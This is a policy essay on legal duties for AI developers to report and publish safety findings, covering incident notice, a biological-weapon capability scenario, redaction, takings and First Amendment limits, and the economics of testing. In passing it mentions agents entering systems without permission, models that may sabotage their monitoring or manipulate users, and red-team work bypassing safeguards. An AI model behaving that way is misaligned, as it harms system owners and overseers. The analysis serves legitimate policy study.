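Anonymity will be hard to preserve with so few frontier developers. If an office reviews only one incident in a year, it has nothing to aggregate it with, and readers could probably guess the company from the news. A cautious office might then publish only the number of reports, and other developers would learn nothing from that. A better rule would require the office to publish a short account of each incident within a few months, after removing dangerous details and trade secrets.

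### Telling victims and other developers

California, New York, Illinois and the EU Code make developers report incidents to governments without requiring them to tell the victim. Other laws may require developers to tell the victim, such as the data-breach laws described earlier, but whether those apply depends on what kind of data the intruder took.

A duty to warn victims would be among the easiest to enforce. A developer that learned its model had entered a system without permission would have to notify the system's owner within, say, 72 hours. The notice would give the times, accounts and files involved. If the developer said nothing, the victim could testify to that, so a prosecutor wouldn't have to rely on the developer's records. OpenAI's notice to Services Australia would clearly have been late under a rule like this.

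The law would need an exception for owners whom the developer can't identify, perhaps requiring the developer to notify the hosting company instead. It might also let the police request a short delay during an investigation, as many data-breach laws do.

Companies that build on a model receive more information under European law than victims do. The transparency chapter in the European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* comes with a documentation form that marks each item for downstream companies, the AI Office or national authorities. This is differential disclosure in practice, but the form only describes the model and isn't a system for warning recipients about incidents.

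The Code's reporting channels let downstream companies and users alert the developer when something goes wrong, but the Code doesn't require the developer to warn them in turn. A recital recognises the importance of cooperating with downstream companies and mentions agreements to share risk information, but recitals aren't commitments.

Other developers depend on companies sharing findings voluntarily, including through the Frontier Model Forum's private agreement. A regulator could forward the technical details of reports to every developer that might have the same flaw, including those that hadn't joined a sharing scheme.

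### A laboratory finds that its model can help build a biological weapon

Suppose a large developer tests whether an unreleased model can help people without biology training plan the steps for making a dangerous pathogen. The people using the model do far better than a second group that has only a search engine. Outside biologists agree that the help is real. A weaker version of the ability then turns up in an older model that customers already use.

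This is not a critical safety incident under the state definitions, because nobody has suffered harm and no model deceived its developer. The finding is evidence of a catastrophic risk, so a summary would belong in the transparency report if the developer released the new model. The quarterly summaries to the state cover only internal use, and the developer could argue that they need not include this finding because the danger comes from outsiders. If the developer never released the new model, it might have no duty under SB 53 to report that model's result to anyone.

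In the EU, a signatory would have to give the AI Office the evaluation results by the day of release. It might also have to update its report on the older model if the discovery undermined the case for that model's safety.

Here is a fuller plan, with illustrative deadlines that run from the day the developer concludes that the model crossed a threshold in its own framework:

| Recipient | When | What it should get | What to leave out |
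|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing institute with biosecurity staff | Within 72 hours | Access to both models, the study design, transcripts and scores, through a secure channel | Commercial plans |
| Regulator | Within 72 hours, with a full risk assessment before any release | Which models have the ability, who can use them, the safeguards | Transcripts and laboratory steps |
| Emergency office | Within 72 hours; immediately if a user seems to be building a weapon | The type of threat and a contact; for a real attempt, the suspected pathogen and location | How the model gives the help |
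| Other developers | Within two weeks, after government specialists have checked the text | The kind of test that revealed the ability, and safeguards that reduced it | Test questions, pathogen names, training data |
| Companies that build on the older model | The day a fix is ready | The version to install and the biology requests it will refuse | The study's detailed results |
| Affected third party | Immediately, if there is one | For a DNA supplier that a suspicious user has contacted, the order and account details | Anything else about the model |
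| The public | At release, or within 90 days if the new model stays internal | That the models crossed the threshold, what the developer did, and who checked it | Anything that would help someone repeat the result |

The institute should receive the finding first because it can check whether the result is real. But the regulator shouldn't have to wait for that confirmation, since customers are still using the older model. The developer should also try to fix that model before any public announcement, because an announcement might prompt people to test what the model will tell them.

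Kolt and colleagues would give participating developers and experts much more, including evidence on which pathogens the model identified as most dangerous and accessible. They argue that other developers need detailed knowledge of a risk to manage it. But the institute could run the dangerous test on competitors' models itself and tell each company how its own model did, which would keep the test questions in one place.

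Most of these deadlines would be easy to check, because a named recipient would know when the information arrived. The deadline for the fix would be harder to check, since only the developer knows when the fix is ready, so a law would need an outer limit of perhaps 30 days. A trigger based on the developer's own threshold is easier to prove than one based on "real help", but the developer could set the threshold high.

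### One office or several

Having a single recipient makes a breach of the duty to report easy to prove, gives the developer only one form to file during a crisis, and means fewer people know the secret. But no single office in the table of recipients could do everything the bioweapon example requires. Kolt and colleagues suggest that specialised cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies might be the best recipients in their fields.

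Sending every report to several offices also has risks. Each office might assume that another was handling the report, and the same weapons data would be stored on more servers.

A sensible compromise is for the developer to file once, with one office, which must then forward the relevant parts to a fixed list of specialists within a day. This keeps the developer's duty simple by leaving the sorting to the state. The developer should still notify victims directly, because forwarding would delay the news.

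This compromise depends on the office meeting a deadline, but the three state AI acts tell offices to review developers' reports without saying how soon. New York's law on cyberattacks against local governments does set a deadline. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. Executive Law Section 711-C*, the state office has a 48-hour limit that starts when a report asks it for advice or technical help. An AI law could similarly require the office to decide within 48 hours who else needs to see a report.

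### Offices without enough experts

The Frontier Model Forum warns that those able to receive reports may not be able to act on them. A developer could comply fully with SB 53 and its report could still go unread for a month.

In the Carnegie report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. Verification requires officials who can tell a weak claim from a strong one. Officials also have to sort incident reports by urgency and importance, which the Carnegie report counts among California's key early choices. Michael Chen, who contributed to the Carnegie report, now works at the Office of Emergency Services, so the office has at least some of the relevant expertise.

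California's short form makes triage harder than it needs to be because it has no questions about whether the danger is continuing, who else is at risk, or whether other companies' models might have the same flaw. An official with no training in machine learning could use those three answers to do a decent first sort, and pass the difficult cases to a testing institute.

The office's work may soon grow. In September, Governor Newsom asked it and another agency to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that the recommendations he released in November include cutting the 15-day deadline to 48 hours. The state could hardly use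 the proposed shutdown power well if it learned of an incident two weeks later.

Faster reports will contain less analysis. The Frontier Model Forum objects to deadlines that assume a developer has found the root cause, because such deadlines produce unreliable reports. This concern is a good reason to require a second report later and to hire people who can understand it, but it isn't a strong objection to a 48-hour deadline under California's current form, which doesn't require developers to state the cause.

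New York can pay for such staff with fees from developers. Under the act as the governor first signed it, the new office charges these fees to fund its oversight, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. This income grows with the number of companies the office supervises, but it won't by itself let the office match those companies' salaries.

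## What limits a duty to publish?

A duty to publish faces objections that a duty to report mostly avoids, because a regulator can keep a report secret and another developer can sign a confidentiality agreement, but nobody can take a finding back from the public. A published finding may help an attacker or reveal a trade secret. The US Constitution also restricts what a government can make a company say, and federal policy may override state law. Published findings may also have few readers.

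### Findings that help an attacker

An information hazard is a risk that arises when true information reaches people who could misuse it. The argument against publishing a finding is that it would let someone do harm they otherwise couldn't, that a public report would reach that person, and that nobody could withdraw the report afterwards. All three are true of a working method for bypassing a model's safeguards, or of a transcript in which a model corrects a user's mistakes in growing a pathogen.

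Developers can publish most of what they learn with little danger. The news that a model crossed a danger threshold is useful to a customer or a legislator, but it gives an attacker little except a reason to try. The danger is usually in the method, which the developer can leave out. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information from a model if that information is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form". The law applies this principle to models, but the same reasoning extends to safety reports. A sentence that repeats a textbook adds no danger, though a report that gathered scattered facts into a usable plan would.

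Timing also limits a duty to publish. Describing a software vulnerability is dangerous until the owner has fixed it, so security researchers often give the owner about 90 days before they publish. A developer can likewise fix a model that runs on its own servers, but not one whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies. A delay also doesn't make instructions for building a weapon safe to publish.

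Anthropic had to decide what to withhold from *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). The report describes how a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's Claude model against about thirty organisations, and how much of the work the model did by itself. It leaves out the victims' names, which protects them. It also leaves out the technical traces, such as internet addresses and file signatures, that defenders use to search for an intruder. That omission is harder to justify, and some security researchers complained that they could neither check the account nor look for the same attackers in their own networks.

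A developer can also abuse this objection by calling an embarrassing result dangerous, and readers of a redacted page can't tell the difference. The best remedy is for an outsider to read the whole document. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic gave METR internal materials and answered its questions about the company's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. They also cite a case in which a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Government testers in Britain and the United States found ways around non-public versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, and the companies used the results to strengthen them. The testers could do this work without first publishing the weaknesses.

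A law could require the developer to publish a cryptographic hash of each withheld passage, which is a short string computed from the text. If anyone changed a word, the hash would no longer match, so an investigator who later obtained the passage could check that it was the original.

### What counts as a trade secret

In American law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Developers argue that they spend heavily to learn this information, that publication gives it to rivals for free, and that companies will therefore invest less. This argument is persuasive for training methods and data sources, and even for negative results.

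Commercial confidentiality is a much less persuasive reason to withhold information about incidents. Disclosing that an agent deleted a customer's records would embarrass its developer, but it wouldn't help a competitor build a better model. The technical cause might reveal something about the developer's systems, so it may deserve protection even though the event doesn't.

SB 53 allows a redaction only if it is "necessary" to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must justify the redaction and keep the original for five years, but it retains much of the control. According to AGORA's copy of the act, no official approves a redaction in advance, and the developer must describe what it removed only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". The section also does not expressly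 require the developer to hand over the original, so the attorney general would have to demand it in an investigation.

Developers can also keep a detail out of a transparency report more easily by omitting it than by redacting it, because the act requires only summaries of risk assessments. Leaving a detail out of a summary isn't redaction, so the developer doesn't have to justify the omission or, under this clause, keep the detail. The redaction rule probably matters more for safety frameworks, which developers must publish in full. Legislators could close the gap by requiring developers to keep the full assessment behind each summary.

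The EU protects trade secrets by limiting who sees them. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to keep confidential the information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code, and to request only what they strictly need. Article 55 extends this protection to what developers of the most capable models submit.

American courts have so far wanted specifics from companies that claim secrecy. Since January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) has required developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data that covers twelve topics, such as its sources, its size and whether it includes personal information. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* (2026) reports that the judge, Jesus Bernal, accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's claims "generalized"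 and "abstract". OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries. xAI answers that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

### When publication takes property

A company whose trade secret would become public could also argue that the duty takes its property. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property without just compensation, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property protected by this rule.

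Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides to get permission to sell them. From 1972 to 1978, federal law guaranteed the confidentiality of data that companies marked as trade secrets. The Court held that disclosing data from those years could be a taking, because Monsanto had reasonably relied on that guarantee. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after Congress changed the law in 1978, because it then knew that the agency might disclose the data and chose to apply anyway.

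A developer that releases a new model in California today is in a similar position to Monsanto after 1978, because it knows in advance from SB 53 what it will have to publish. xAI has a somewhat better argument against AB 2013, which covers systems released since January 2022, more than two years before the law was enacted.

The Ninth Circuit's *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025) makes takings claims harder to win in the western states this federal appeals court covers. Oregon requires drug manufacturers to report price information to the state, which may publish even trade secrets when the public interest requires it. PhRMA, a drug industry association, argued that this was a taking on its face. The court rejected the claim, and even the judge who dissented on other points agreed that Oregon's long-standing public-interest exception made it unreasonable to expect absolute secrecy.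 Inverse Condemnation, a property-law blog, notes that Oregon had not actually disclosed any trade secrets, so a company that lost a valuable one might have a stronger claim. PhRMA (2026) asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, arguing that it would leave manufacturers with no takings claims.

*Monsanto* could also make it harder for a state to publish reports it collected in confidence. If California later decided to publish the incident reports and internal-risk summaries that it had exempted from its public-records law, developers could argue that they had relied on its promise of confidentiality, as Monsanto did. The state could reply that SB 53 always allowed it to share incident reports with other officials, but that is much narrower disclosure than publication. A legislature that may want to publish some of this material should say so before collecting it.

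### What the government can make a company say

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make anyone speak, companies included. A duty to publish a safety report compels speech, so its survival depends largely on how strictly the courts examine it. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, distinguish three standards:

| Standard | When it applies | What the government must show |
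|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates the content of speech | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law; few laws survive |
| Intermediate scrutiny | To commercial speech | A substantial interest that the law directly advances, without demanding more than necessary |
| *Zauderer* review | To "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial disclosures | A reasonable connection to a substantial interest and no undue burden; most laws survive |

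The most lenient standard comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed the state to require him to disclose this, because an advertiser has little constitutional interest in withholding accurate information about its own terms.

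In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) the Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to a California law that made pregnancy centres post notices about state services, including abortion, saying that abortion was anything but an "uncontroversial" topic. Companies have since argued, with mixed results, that scientific disputes count as controversies too. The Ninth Circuit upheld a required notice about radiation from mobile phones in 2019, but courts later struck down mandatory cancer warnings for acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk.

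Experts disagree at least as much about whether AI models could cause a catastrophe. A law that made every developer print "this model may help terrorists" would be very hard to defend in court. SB 53 instead requires developers to describe their findings in their own words, and they may say that they found no danger.

### Facts, policies and opinions

Letting companies write their own reports doesn't always protect a disclosure law from a First Amendment challenge. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), X Corp. challenged California's AB 587, which required social media platforms to report twice a year on how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The original law demanded at least 161 separate disclosures, according to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024).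 The Ninth Circuit held that the challenged reports weren't commercial speech, because they made a company restate its practices "in language prescribed by the State" and imply an opinion on disputed questions, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment* (2024). The court therefore applied strict scrutiny and ruled against California.

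New York adopted a nearly identical law, and in August 2026 a federal judge there upheld it under *Zauderer*. Mondaq's *S.D.N.Y. Upholds New York's Social Media Content Moderation Disclosure Law* (2026) says the conflict makes it more likely that the Supreme Court will have to decide the question. Both courts, however, distinguish a company's existing policies from its reasons for having them, and the New York judge would not have counted a forced explanation of those reasons as commercial speech.

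The closest parallel to catastrophic-risk reporting is a climate case, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, which the Ninth Circuit decided by two votes to one on 9 November 2026. It concerned two California laws. SB 253 requires large companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires them to publish reports on the financial risks that climate change poses to them. The court reached three different results, all of them preliminary:

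- **Emissions from a company's own operations and the energy it buys:** California may require these figures. They are facts about the company, and the law passed intermediate scrutiny.
- **Emissions by suppliers, customers and other third parties:** this requirement probably violates the First Amendment. The link to the reporting company's own business is too weak for commercial speech.
- **Climate-risk reports:** the whole of SB 261 is probably unconstitutional.

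Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains the last result. Companies would have had to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and judge how climate change should affect their strategy. The court saw these as subjective judgments on a politically contested subject, made within a framework the state had prescribed. It suggested that California could encourage voluntary disclosure instead.

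Judge Mark Bennett dissented in part and would have blocked even the requirement to disclose basic emissions figures. In his view, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026), information about a company doesn't become commercial speech just because investors might find it useful. If the Supreme Court adopted that position, much of SB 53 would be at risk.

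xAI's challenge to AB 2013 is the first of these disputes to concern AI developers directly. On 4 March 2026 Judge Bernal refused to suspend the law. He reasoned that facts about training data help people to choose between models, which makes the summaries commercial speech, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). But he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of *Zauderer*, and Sokhansanj and Arnold point out that he left xAI "a distinct possibility" of winning later.

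The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges seemed sceptical of the company's case and cited the Oregon and climate decisions. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and AB 2013 remained in effect.

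### The most exposed parts of a transparency report

These rulings allow a rough ranking of what SB 53 makes developers publish. The ranking is an inference from cases about other laws, and a Supreme Court decision could change it.

| What the developer must publish | Closest comparison | Risk in court |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions | Terms of service; training-data summaries | Low |
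| How far outside evaluators took part | Emissions from a company's own operations | Low |
| Results of tests already run | Emissions from a company's own operations | Fairly low |
| The safety framework | Existing content policies, but under headings that the state chose | Moderate |
| Assessment of catastrophic risk | Climate-risk reports | High |
| Justification for changing the framework | Reasons for a content policy | High |

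California has a reasonable defence of the risk assessment. In a climate-risk report, a company describes how the world may change around it, while an AI developer assesses its own product, which it knows better than anyone else. The developer also chooses its own thresholds and methods. But SB 53 defines catastrophic risk for every developer, the subject is politically disputed, and an estimate of a disaster that has never happened is a prediction, however carefully the developer makes it.

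A legislature could reduce the risk by asking only for the facts behind the assessment, such as which tests the developer ran, what the scores were, and whether the model reached a threshold in the developer's framework. Reporting these facts doesn't require a prediction. Readers would lose the developer's overall judgment, which may be the most informative part, unless the developer volunteered it.

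A lack of evidence can also weaken a duty to publish. Morrison Foerster report that in the climate case, the court rejected California's claim that it was preventing misleading statements, because the record didn't show that companies which discussed climate change routinely misled anyone. SB 53 opens with a finding that some developers' voluntary reporting isn't "consistent and sufficient", but a court would probably want examples. Legislators should also specify that the legally safer duties remain in force if a court strikes down the others. SB 253 has such a clause, yet the Ninth Circuit still sent the question back to the lower court, and WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) warns that the whole law could be struck down.

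### Are private reports safer?

In the Oregon drug case, the Ninth Circuit applied intermediate scrutiny to a requirement that companies file reports with a state agency. *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, a summary in the legal newsletter Part of the Appeal, concludes that such requirements face strict scrutiny in that court only if they compel a political or ideological statement.

A reporting requirement can fail in court even if the reports go to the state, as California's requirement for social media companies did in 2024. Those reports dealt with hate speech and disinformation, and the state planned to publish them. SB 53's requirement to report incidents seems fairly secure because the reports are confidential and describe events that have already happened.

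The regular summaries of risk from internal use are less clear-cut. They are confidential, which helps the state's case. But they require judgments about the future, and they concern models that may never be sold, which makes them harder to call commercial speech. A company that objected to them would have a stronger case than one that objected to reporting a break-in, but probably a weaker one than the companies that challenged the climate-risk reports.

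### Can federal policy override the states?

In an executive order of 11 December 2025, President Trump adopted the view that a patchwork of state rules burdens AI companies and that one national policy should replace it. The order directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that may unconstitutionally require developers to disclose information, and the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. It also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with burdensome laws.

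An executive order binds federal agencies but can't override a state law. Only an act of Congress, a valid rule from an agency authorized by Congress, or a court ruling can do that. The Justice Department's task force can ask courts to strike down state laws, but it must base its case on the Constitution or a conflicting federal law, not on the December order.

After the executive order, New York and Illinois still completed their laws, and California's stayed in force. SB 53's author, Scott Wiener, said it was "absurd" for the federal government to do nothing about AI and tell the states to do the same, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He thought SB 53 would make a good national standard.

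Congress could still pre-empt state laws, as the White House has recommended. Developers would then have to publish only what federal law required, which might be nothing. A bipartisan House bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would have the Federal Trade Commission set disclosure rules for training data, but a summary of training data contains few safety findings. A federal disclosure law would also face the same First Amendment tests as a state one. Pre-emption therefore limits which government can require publication, but doesn't give developers a reason to think publication is harmful.

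### Does anyone read the reports?

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandatory disclosure usually fails even when it is legal. For it to work, legislators must choose the right information, companies must present it properly, and people must notice it, read it, understand it and make a better decision because of it. Any of these steps can fail. People also face so many disclosures, from mortgage documents to software terms, that ignoring most of them is sensible. Legislators keep adding more because a disclosure law requires little of them and looks like action.

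The criticism fits transparency reports well if they are meant for ordinary users. Some system cards run to more than a hundred pages, and someone who wants AI help with a letter won't read one first. Even if they did, they couldn't do much about a catastrophic risk to other people.

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied targeted transparency, in which a law requires the disclosure of specific, comparable facts for a specific purpose. They found that it can work if the information reaches people when they are making a decision, in a form they can use, and if companies notice the changed decisions and respond. Their best-known example is the letter grade that Los Angeles restaurants have had to display at the door since 1998, which a diner can read in a second.

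Evidence for that example is weaker than it once seemed. Jin and Leslie (2003) found that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell after the grades appeared, but Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) attributed the apparent improvement to a salmonella outbreak that had distorted the earlier figures. The climate case is better evidence. According to WilmerHale, the court credited studies that found emissions fell by about 7% to 8% when companies had to report their own emissions. Few consumers read emissions tables, so the effect presumably came from investors, specialists and the companies' own managers.

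AI safety reports have a small audience. Hospitals choosing a model, insurers setting premiums and researchers comparing laboratories have reasons to read them. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which describes its brief in support of transparency, argues that large AI companies control the information about how their systems work and that disclosure laws can break that control. Disclosure laws can do this only if somebody can use what the companies disclose. A hospital can't compare two developers if one reports a score and the other only describes its safety culture.

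A law should require developers to report a few facts in a standard form, such as whether an outside evaluator tested the released version and how many working days the evaluator had. Companies would learn to meet the requirement, and some would improve the reported figure without improving the model, but the longer report could remain available to anyone who wants to check.

### What developers could still have to publish

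Suppose a legislature accepts every one of these objections. It leaves out methods that would help an attacker and genuine trade secrets, asks for no predictions or reasons, and writes for readers who will give the report five minutes. A developer whose model can give some help with biological weapons could still have to publish something like this, with invented details:

> We tested this model for help with biological weapons from 3 to 28 March. Two outside organisations had 20 working days to test the release version. The model reached the second of the three thresholds in our framework. We added safeguards on 4 April, and one of the organisations then tested them. We have withheld the test questions and answers to protect public safety. Both organisations have read them and agree that we should not publish them.

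The notice contains only past events and facts about the developer's own product, so it resembles the emissions figures that California may collect. It does not explain how to carry out an attack or copy the product. A hospital could quickly compare it with another developer's notice, and an attorney general could check each statement against contracts and test logs and with the two organisations.

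The same approach works for incidents. Once the developer has fixed the flaw, it could publish the date of the incident, what the model did, how many outside systems the model entered, the general type of failure, and when the developer told those systems' owners. It would give the regulator the logs and its estimate of the chance of a worse incident.

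## Does a duty to disclose discourage testing?

Most disclosure duties cover only what a developer knows, so they can give it a reason not to test. A developer that never tested whether its model could help someone make biological weapons would have no results to put in a public notice. American home sellers have a similar incentive. Federal law requires sellers of most homes built before 1978 to disclose any lead paint they know about, but it doesn't require them to test for it, so an owner who has never tested can truthfully report knowing of none.

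### When silence counts as bad news

Economists first asked whether the law needs to compel disclosure. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist who sells closed boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds up to 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. If the seller says nothing, a sensible buyer assumes the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have gained by saying so. A seller who promises "at least six" must have exactly six, since one with seven would have promised seven. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number, even if it is low. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, likewise finds that buyers assume any product information a salesman withholds is unfavourable.

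By this reasoning, customers would assume the worst of an AI developer that published no safety results, so developers would publish them without a law. But the argument requires that developers can't lie, that customers can easily check their claims, and that customers know the developer has results to disclose. Laws against false statements help with lying, but the other two conditions fail. Checking an evaluation can take experts weeks. And as *Declare and Justify* (2024) points out, developers don't know what a model can do until they test it, and sometimes not even then. Customers therefore can't tell whether a silent developer has bad results or none.

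AI customers also have less reason than apple buyers to punish a seller for staying silent, because many victims of an AI accident, such as the owner of a server that an agent breaks into, never bought the model.

### Why a firm may prefer not to know

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that can pay to learn how harmful their products are. Without a duty to disclose, firms publish good results and hide bad ones, because buyers can't tell a firm with a bad result from one that never tested. A duty to disclose makes testing less attractive because firms can no longer hide a bad result, and because buyers no longer suspect an untested firm of hiding one. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) reaches a starker result, that a seller will decline to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory.

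Society may still be better off with the duty. Polinsky and Shavell find that either regime can be better, since a duty reveals more of firms' bad news, while voluntary disclosure leads firms to discover and publish more good news. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, finds that voluntary disclosure makes people spend too much on acquiring information and favours mandatory disclosure for sellers. Some information has no social value because it only gives its owner advance knowledge, but a safety test does have social value if the developer can fix the problems it reveals.

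The case for a duty to disclose is weaker when sellers know more than buyers even before they investigate. Bar-Gill and Porat (2020), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, show that mandatory disclosure no longer gives the ideal outcome in that situation. AI engineers often have this kind of prior knowledge because they have seen how the previous model behaved. Under a duty to disclose, those who expect a bad result have the most reason not to test for it.

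Stricter enforcement can make the problem worse. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2017) models a regulator that may catch and fine a firm for hiding a result. More monitoring reduces hiding, but it also reduces testing. Testing is worth less to a firm that planned to hide bad results, because it now expects a fine. The public also trusts a silent firm more when a regulator has been monitoring closely and found nothing hidden, so the firm gains less from testing to prove its quality. In this model, more monitoring can do harm even if it costs nothing. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, finds that higher damages or better detection can make a seller disclose less often, presumably because buyers will pay a silent seller more if they can recover damages later.

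### A worked example

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to test a model for a particular flaw. The amounts are invented and in millions of dollars:

- *p* = 0.2 is the probability that the flaw exists.
- *c* = 2 is the cost of the test.
- *F* = 20 is the cost of fixing the flaw.
- *D* is what disclosing the flaw costs the developer in lawsuits, lost customers and bad press.
- *A* = 60 is what the flaw costs the developer if it stays unfixed.

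Assume that the test always finds the flaw and that the developer always fixes what it finds. Testing then costs *c* + *p*(*F* + *D*) on average, and not testing costs *pA*. A developer that cares only about money will test if

*c* + *p*(*F* + *D*) < *pA*.

| Situation | Cost of testing | Cost of not testing | Does the developer test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to disclose | 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 6 | 12 | Yes |
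| Duty to disclose, *D* = 40 | 2 + 0.2 × 60 = 14 | 12 | No |
| Duty to disclose, *D* = 25 | 2 + 0.2 × 45 = 11 | 12 | Yes |
| Duty to disclose, *D* = 40, expected fine of 3 for not testing | 14 | 15 | Yes |

With *D* = 40, any expected fine above 2 makes testing worthwhile again. If regulators caught only one in ten developers that skipped the test, the fine itself would have to exceed 20. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation would be too small here even if regulators caught every one.

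The condition is equivalent to *A* − *D* > *F* + *c*/*p*. With these numbers, the developer tests only if an unfixed flaw would cost it at least 30 more than disclosure would. This helps explain a disagreement about lawsuits. An article in Lawfare argues that the threat of court judgments can push AI companies towards safer practices, which in the example means raising *A*. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, expects the same threat to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. Both could be right, because victims can sue over an unfixed flaw and can use disclosed test results as evidence. If a new liability rule raised *A* and *D* by 20 each, the developer's decision wouldn't change.

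Polinsky and Shavell find that the conflict between disclosure and testing disappears if firms compensate customers for all harm, even when the firm was not careless. Customers then don't care about the risk, so disclosing it doesn't affect sales. But a catastrophe could cost more than the developer is worth, in which case the developer couldn't pay full compensation.

### What the example leaves out

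A clean test can increase sales. If it added 3 in sales, testing with *D* = 40 would cost the developer 11.6 on average instead of 14, and the developer would test after all.

*A* includes only the developer's losses. Suppose the flaw would also cost outsiders 500. With *D* = 40, the developer still skips the test because skipping saves it 2, but this exposes outsiders to an expected loss of 100.

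The example also treats testing as a yes-or-no choice, when developers can choose how thoroughly to test. A developer that feared disclosure could run a quick test that would probably find nothing. This seems a more likely response than not testing, and outsiders would find it harder to detect.

A test can also cause an accident. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the attack on Hugging Face happened during an internal evaluation. Requiring developers to report what goes wrong in their tests makes testing more expensive. With *D* = 25, an extra expected cost of 1 would be enough to make testing no longer worthwhile. Legislators who extend incident reporting to evaluations, as GovAI recommends, should therefore also require developers to test.

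Finally, developers have other reasons to test. They need to know what they are selling, and many of their staff care about safety. A disclosure duty is unlikely to stop them from measuring how well a model writes code. It is more likely to discourage tests with little commercial use, such as those that check whether a model manipulates lonely users or would sabotage its own monitoring.

### How strong is the evidence?

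The economic models show that a disclosure duty could reduce testing, but not that one has done so. Experiments support one step in the argument, that people can have a motive to avoid information. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) summarises these experiments, reporting that people dividing money with someone else use uncertainty as an excuse for selfish choices, and that deliberate ignorance can help them keep a good opinion of themselves. But a company with lawyers and shareholders may behave differently, and Ramakrishnan predicts how AI developers will behave without measuring it.

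Medicine provides evidence of the concealment that disclosure duties are meant to prevent. As Dahm and colleagues recount, Merck withdrew its arthritis drug Vioxx in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes, and it later emerged that the company had failed to warn of the dangers earlier. Congress adopted a reporting duty in 2007, but it is a poor test of whether disclosure discourages research, at least for new drugs, because manufacturers must run trials to get approval anyway.

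For AI, SB 53 has applied only since January 2026. Anthropic still tested Mythos extensively and published much more than the law required. That is mild evidence against a large deterrent effect, but Anthropic promotes itself as a safety-focused company and may not be typical. Outsiders also can't count the tests that developers decided not to run, so a researcher would need the developers' own lists of evaluations from before and after the law took effect. Companies just under the $500 million revenue threshold, which don't have to publish risk assessments, would make a useful comparison group, though there may be only a handful of them.

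### Requiring the test

The most direct remedy is to require testing as well as disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell note that if a government could perfectly regulate what firms find out, it should also make them disclose it. But regulators know too little to specify every useful test. American rules require bicycle makers to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test how a mattress withstands a flame for 30 minutes, but not how toxic its smoke is. These duties are easy to enforce because an inspector can repeat the test, but manufacturers can also learn from them which dangers they don't have to examine.

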